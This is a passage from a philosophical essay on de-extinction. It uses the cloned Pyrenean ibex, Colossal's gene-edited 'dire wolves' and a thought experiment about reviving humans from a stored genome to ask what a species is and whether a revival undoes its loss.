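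Even a healthy bucardo clone would not have brought back a population, because there was no male for her to breed with. García-González and Margalida (2014), in *The Arguments against Cloning the Pyrenean Wild Goat*, objected to a second attempt partly because all the cells came from one old, infertile and inbred female. They also pointed out that more than 100 goats of a closely related subspecies were living 20 kilometers away. The bucardo was only a subspecies, so its species never died out, but humans have no living relatives that close.

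Colossal Biosciences, a company in Texas, made a bolder claim in April 2025, when it announced that it had revived the dire wolf, a large predator that died out in the Americas around 12,000 years ago. Its scientists had made 20 edits in 14 genes of gray wolf cells, put the cells' nuclei into dogs' eggs and used dogs as surrogate mothers. According to Scientific American's *This Company Claimed to ‘De-extinct’ Dire Wolves. Then the Fighting Started*, the company says that 15 of the edits match dire wolf sequences.

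The biologist Jerry Coyne puts the difference between the two species at 12 million letters of DNA, which agrees with the company's own figures. Its chief science officer told Scientific American that the two species share 99.5% of their DNA, and half a percent of a genome of about 2.5 billion letters is a little over 12 million. The 15 matching edits therefore remove about one in 800,000 of the differences. Coyne (2026), in *Colossal Biosciences continues to tout its faux “dire wolves”*, calls the animals gray wolves with a few changes to their appearance.

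Even the white coat doesn't come from the dire wolf's pigment genes. Lynch, in *Colossal Disinformation*, quotes the company's explanation that the dire wolf's variants of those genes can make gray wolves deaf or blind, so it lightened the fur by changing other genes. Lynch, a biologist and a fierce critic of the company, adds that human children differ from their parents by around 150 mutations, so if 20 changes made a new species, every child would be a new species. This argument is a little unfair, since it matters which letters change as well as how many. But nobody has shown that these 20 changes are the ones that made a dire wolf what it was.

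The Canid Specialist Group of the International Union for Conservation of Nature responded within two weeks. In *Conservation perspectives on gene editing in wild canids* (2025), the group concluded that the three animals are not dire wolves, or even proxies for them. It saw no evidence that they looked like dire wolves, or any different from gray wolves, and noted that the mammoths and giant ground sloths that dire wolves hunted are also extinct. Colossal defends its work as "functional de-extinction", which Lynch takes to mean making modified animals that look and act like extinct ones. National Geographic's *What a New Litter of ‘Dire Wolves’ Reveals* (2026) reports that the company announced two more pups on December 1, 2026, bringing the pack to five.

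The table asks whether each creature belongs to the group that had died out.

| What a species or subspecies is | The cloned ibex | The edited wolves | A child from the crystal |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A class defined by traits** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **An individual that can't return (Delord)** | No | No | No |
| **A lineage that needs preserved material (Piotrowska)** | Yes, if she could have grown up to breed | No, if the company wrote the edits from scratch | No |
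| **A lineage that accurate copying can continue (Campbell)** | Yes | No | Yes |

The gene-edited wolves don't count as members of the extinct species under any of the views, so they don't help us choose between the views. Their human equivalent would be a few chimpanzees gene-edited to be hairless. Philosophers disagree about the child recreated from the genome stored in crystal, because she is a far better copy than the wolves but, unlike the ibex, has no physical link to the original.

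Slater and Clatterbuck think there may be no single right answer to whether we should class a revived mammoth with the old mammoths, because it depends on what we want to know. A doctor in the village could safely use our medical textbooks, so for her the children are *Homo sapiens*. Someone drawing a family tree might hesitate to call them that. If Slater and Clatterbuck are right, we can't decide whether the revival undoes the loss by first deciding what species the villagers are.

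### What a revival brings back

Suppose that revivers use the crystal after 100 years, when the artificial persons whom humans raised are still running the schools and libraries. Or suppose that explorers find the crystal in the salt after a million years, when nobody remembers us.

| | After 100 years | After a million years |
|---|---|---|
| **Persons** | Human persons exist again, if somebody brings up the children well | The same |
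| **The type** | Restored | Restored |
| **The lineage** | Restored for Campbell and lost for Delord; for Piotrowska, restored only if there are embryos or other preserved cells | The same, but embryos and cells are unlikely to have lasted |
| **Cultural inheritance** | Largely restored | Almost entirely lost |
| **The object of human loyalty** | Restored, whether we are loyal to human beings or to a people with a shared history | Restored only if we are loyal to human beings as such |

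The biological rows are nearly the same in both columns. The length of the gap matters in practice because, according to Odenbaugh, nobody can recover information from DNA after about 1.5 million years, even in the best conditions. But if the crystal works, a million years does no more damage to the type than a hundred. The extra time does destroy culture, so if the shorter gap seems much less bad to you, you may care more about human languages, music and memories than about the species.

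The gap may also seem bad because of the lives missing from it, which no revival can restore. About 130 million babies are born each year, so at that rate a 100-year gap means 13 billion people who never live, and a million-year gap means 130 trillion. But these are missing *persons*, and in the 100-year case artificial persons could have taken their place.

Campbell and Whittle suggest that conservationists who can't save every species might let some go through a "managed extinction", freezing their cells so that later generations can bring them back. Few of us would accept this for *Homo sapiens*, even if the last humans died old and content and the crystal storing our genome was safe in its cave. One reason is that nobody may ever use it. Sandler, in *The Ethics of Reviving Long Extinct Species*, worries that people will let living species dwindle because they see stored DNA as insurance.

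But suppose our successors were guaranteed to revive us after 100 years, and would live well in the meantime. Someone who values *Homo sapiens* only as a type should hardly mind the interruption, just as a music lover doesn't mind that nobody is playing a certain quartet this evening. The interruption might matter a great deal, though, to someone who shares Cohen's wish to keep the particular thing we have, or to a grandmother who wanted to leave her house to her own family.

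### The same genes on another planet

Life on a distant planet could, by an enormous coincidence, produce people whose genes fall within the human range. They would share no ancestors with us, but could have children with us if we met.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher would be more willing than Hull to accept that a species could arise twice. He discusses a kind of whiptail lizard that, according to naturalists, began when two other species interbred. He imagines it dying out and the same two species producing it again, and asks what biological purpose it would serve to call the new lizards a different species. But the new lizards would be related to the old ones through their shared parent species, whereas the distant people aren't related to us at all.

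Suppose everyone on Earth dies peacefully while the distant people flourish. If the type is what matters, the end of humans on Earth only reduces the number of humans, and *Homo sapiens* survives. Yet if astronomers told the last woman on Earth about the distant people, she might be glad for them without seeing them as any kind of continuation. This suggests the type isn't what most of us care about when we hope that humans will survive.

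The villagers have the same type of genes as the distant people, but they would seem less like strangers. Slater and Clatterbuck observe about mammoths that the traits of revived animals depend on the traits of the dead ones. Likewise, if humans had evolved with six fingers, the villagers would have six fingers too, while the distant people would still have five. The villagers also exist partly because someone in Southampton hoped they would. This gives us some reason to think of them as late descendants, or at least heirs.

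However, this reason depends on having ties to people on Earth. An alien with no such ties could compare the village with an equally happy one on the distant planet and see no reason to prefer ours. If she thinks the universe is better for having humans in it, the people on the distant planet make it better just as we do.

### If the villagers were not *Homo sapiens*

Delord and Piotrowska would say that the villagers belong to a new species. Is their existence any less good for that?

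Lean (2020), in *Why wake the dead?*, rejects three arguments that revived animals ought to belong to the original species. One is that otherwise we couldn't call the process de-extinction. Lean answers that what unites de-extinction techniques is their use of what extinct populations left behind. Another is that animals of a new species would be inauthentic and therefore not valuable. Lean replies that people and cultures differ in how much they value authenticity, and that a new species will often be just as desirable as an old one.

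The remaining argument is that we owe it to a species we destroyed to bring it back. Lean finds this unconvincing. Sandler explains that a species has no interests of its own, so nobody can wrong it, and the members whom people did wrong are dead. Unlike mammoths, though, humans can ask others to do things after we are gone. If the last humans had made their successors promise to revive them, the successors might owe it to them to try. But the last humans would probably have been asking for people who could laugh at their jokes, and creating a village of such people would keep the promise, however Delord classified them.

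Sandler also thinks that belonging to the right species wouldn't be enough to restore what was lost. He argues that much of a wild species' value depends on how it evolved and on the other creatures it lived among, and cloning doesn't recreate any of that. Clones could still have new value, for instance as a scientific achievement or a wonder to look at. Campbell would reply that a high-fidelity copy of a huia has an ancient design, so it preserves at least part of the species' history.

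Campbell is right about design, but design is only part of a history. The villagers would have hands and brains that evolution shaped in Africa long ago. That alone wouldn't connect them to the people who wrote the *Iliad*. They would need teachers for that, and the successors could learn the same lessons.

It would also be odd to tell the villagers that they mattered as wonders or achievements. They would matter as persons, whatever their species.

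Finally, suppose that the revivers bring up two groups of children in the same village, one from frozen embryos and the other from the crystal. They all go to the same school and read the same books. On Piotrowska's account, only the embryo children continue the human lineage. When they grow up, some of them marry people from the crystal group. Their babies inherit material from the embryo side, so they continue the lineage too, and after a few centuries of such marriages nearly everyone in the village does. If the lineage had great value in itself, each of those marriages would have helped to repair a terrible loss, yet it's hard to believe that any of the wedding guests would have noticed.
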